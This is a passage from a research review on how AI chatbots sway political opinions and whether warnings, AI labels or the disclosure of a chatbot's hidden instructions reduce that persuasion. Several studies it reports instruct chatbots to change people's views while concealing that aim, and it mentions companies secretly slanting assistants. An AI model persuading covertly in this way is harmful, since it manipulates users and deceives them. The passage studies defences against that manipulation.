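Lin and colleagues measured trust before the conversation, so the chatbot can't have raised it. But people who trust AI may also be more willing to believe any source, or more eager to give researchers the answer they seem to want. Either tendency could explain why they moved further.

Older Poles may have firmer party loyalties, find typing to a chatbot more awkward, or trust AI less. Trust and age are particularly hard to separate. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey of Polish social media users, average trust in AI was 4.21 out of 5 among people aged 25 to 34 and 1.76 among those aged 65 and over. Among the 880 who had used AI for health questions, the correlation between age and trust was −0.76. The correlation may be weaker among voters in general, but if it is nearly as strong, an analysis of a few hundred people will include very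 few older people who trust AI or young adults who don't, which makes it hard to tell whether age or trust matters.

In an experiment reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, researchers told some of 1,601 American participants that an expert AI had written a message and others that a human expert had. Older people responded less well to messages attributed to the AI than to those attributed to the human, by an estimated 3.1 points out of 100 (interval 0.5 to 5.8). Party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no detectable difference to how people responded to the labels.

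The field experiment by Velez and colleagues doesn't settle whether trust in AI makes people easier to persuade. Hidden persuasion seemed to work better on people who trusted the assistant, but the 95% interval for that difference, estimated from the p-value, runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.13 SD. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, or with one more than three times the size of the average effect.

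Effects also looked larger among the platform's heaviest users and among people who had reported moderate AI use before the study, but most of the differences between groups were too uncertain to support conclusions. In their own experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues ran a planned test of whether familiarity with LLMs mattered and found no difference. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, people who said they knew more about AI seemed less influenced by a slanted chatbot. Together, these results do not consistently suggest that regular users are easier or harder to persuade.

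### A short warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a few sentences could make people warier of AI persuasion. The idea came partly from the election experiments, which found, as had earlier research on conspiracy beliefs, that people who distrust AI change their views less.

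A total of 3,208 Americans took part in two experiments. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as gun sales or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a warning that chatbots sometimes make honest mistakes, but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the chatbot would argue.

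Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's answers by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Revealing which side the chatbot was on had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which is not distinguishable from zero.

"About half" is a rougher figure than that interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced movement by 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4). People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so on these figures the reduction looks closer to a quarter. The two estimates differ because the averages weight the two experiments and their topics differently.

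The chatbots also nearly always argued against people's starting views, so some of the movement was probably the drift towards the middle that usually happens when people with extreme answers are asked again. A warning wouldn't stop that drift, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the measured percentage. On the other hand, people who have just read about manipulation may not want to admit that a chatbot changed their minds.

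Trust in AI changed only slightly in the Canadian result, so people evidently don't have to lose trust in AI in general to become harder to persuade in a particular conversation. A campaign that picked its targets by their general trust in AI could therefore misjudge how they would respond once they suspected its motives.

### Identifying the AI and revealing its instructions

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that knowledge makes a difference. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which presented itself as working for a campaign and argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive.

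One group received no notice. Another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, both before and during the conversation. A third group saw the label and read the instructions the chatbot had been given, which were to change their opinion without revealing that aim.

| Notice | Average movement towards the policy (points out of 100) | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
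| None | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

Revealing the chatbot's instructions to people reduced how far they moved by 6.8 points compared with giving no notice (interval 4.4 to 9.2), after adjusting for their first answers. People given this information also reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not detectably angrier.

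Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it gave people no new information. Even in the group without a label, 98% knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

That can't be the whole explanation, because a label also made little difference when it told most readers something new. In the experiment on written messages, only 31% of people who saw no label assumed that an AI had written the text. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet it changed persuasion by just 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). Learning that an AI wrote an argument may give people little reason to reject it. The researchers had also called the AI an expert and corrected factual errors in its messages, and a less flattering label might have had more effect.

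Older research makes AI look less persuasive partly because it often measured people's opinions of a message instead of changes in their attitudes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes studies in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when they thought the arguments came from an AI.

Results from conversations about conspiracy theories are mixed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot could reduce such beliefs even when people thought it was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI. In that study of 554 people, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell further among those who thought they were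 talking to a human, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. Appearing human may therefore help a chatbot persuade people on some subjects.

### Suspicion of a chatbot that is right

A warning can also make people resist a chatbot that is giving them good information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to correct the belief in a three-round conversation, with instructions to persuade but not to deceive.

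Before the conversation, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data had a liberal skew, and some Democrats read that it had a conservative one. Both groups then talked to the same model. A stronger version of the message added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder warning reduced that change by 23% and the stronger one by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the belief, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger one. In the conversation transcripts, people who had seen the stronger warning wrote and argued more. Their general trust in AI also fell slightly, by 0.10 SD.

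Neither people's trust in AI before the experiment nor their party made a detectable difference to how well the warnings worked, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The warnings reduced persuasion even though the chatbot was defending the view most experts hold. People seem to have responded to a reason to distrust the source, regardless of whether its arguments were sound. An ideal warning would lead voters to reject more false claims while still accepting true ones. None of these experiments tested for that by varying the accuracy of the chatbot's claims. Orchinik and Rand also leave open how their warning would affect persuasion that benefits people.

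Partisan attacks on AI companies could have a similar effect without a formal warning. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group did not have strong opinions about ChatGPT's political bias, but that could change as politicians accuse chatbots of favouring the other side. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people already moved less when a model argued against their party. They may have seen the model as hostile or disliked its argument.

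### Why some warnings fail

Carrella and colleagues had much less success with warnings about advertisements matched to people's personalities. Readers saw a pop-up warning that an advertisement's style seemed tailored to appeal to them, probably because of psychological microtargeting. In each of three studies, people rated how persuasive the advertisements were from 1 to 5.

| Advertisement | First study (666 people) | Second study (432 people) | Third study (669 people) |
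|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, no pop-up | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Matched, with pop-up | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Not matched | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |

The pop-up made a statistically significant difference only in the third study, and even there the matched advertisements kept more than half of their advantage. Its wording may be one reason, since a reader could take "tailored to appeal to you" as a recommendation, and Carrella and colleagues suggest that some did. People also know that advertisements are meant to persuade, so the pop-up revealed less than disclosing the chatbot's hidden instructions did.

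The design may also have hidden some of the effect. Everyone saw advertisements both with and without the pop-up, and in the last two studies everyone first read an explanation of microtargeting. If that explanation made people wary of all the advertisements, comparing the ones with and without a pop-up would not show that wariness. The ratings also don't measure changes in political views.

The warnings that worked gave people a reason to doubt the argument itself, because its source was trying to persuade them, might be leaving out the other side, or favoured their opponents. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument, or that it suits their personality, gives people less reason to doubt it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment supports this explanation, because the partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than an even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased despite their developers'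 efforts.

The format may also matter, since people who become suspicious can raise objections in a conversation but not while reading an advertisement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the cleanest evidence, because their two notices differed only in the information they gave about the chatbot's aim and instructions. But they revealed its aim, method and secrecy together, so they can't tell which of these made people suspicious.

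### Would voters see a warning and heed it?

These experiments made warnings hard to miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their warning on the screen for at least ten seconds and repeated a shorter version throughout the chat. Even then, only 79.1% of people correctly remembered learning about the chatbot's intent. A voter who opens a chatbot on a phone may dismiss a notice without reading it, or may stop paying attention to it after seeing it every day.

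Timing may also matter. In every chatbot experiment where a warning reduced persuasion, the warning came just before the conversation. Noticing a problem later may help less. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 54% of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised its slant when researchers asked, but this did not reduce the chatbot's influence. In the field experiment, the open conversation about a basic income also changed people's attitudes even though they recognised its purpose.

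A campaign can warn people by revealing its chatbot's instructions, but a company that secretly slants its assistant has no reason to do so. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the version that revealed the chatbot's side, and a school or election office could issue it without knowing how any particular chatbot had been instructed. None of these experiments tested whether such a warning still works days or weeks after people read it.

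Campaigns have their own reasons to avoid disclosure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned about the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Of the 1,025 people who reached a notice, only 5 quit while it was on the screen. But participants were paid and had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas a voter who receives the same notice from a real campaign can ignore the chatbot.
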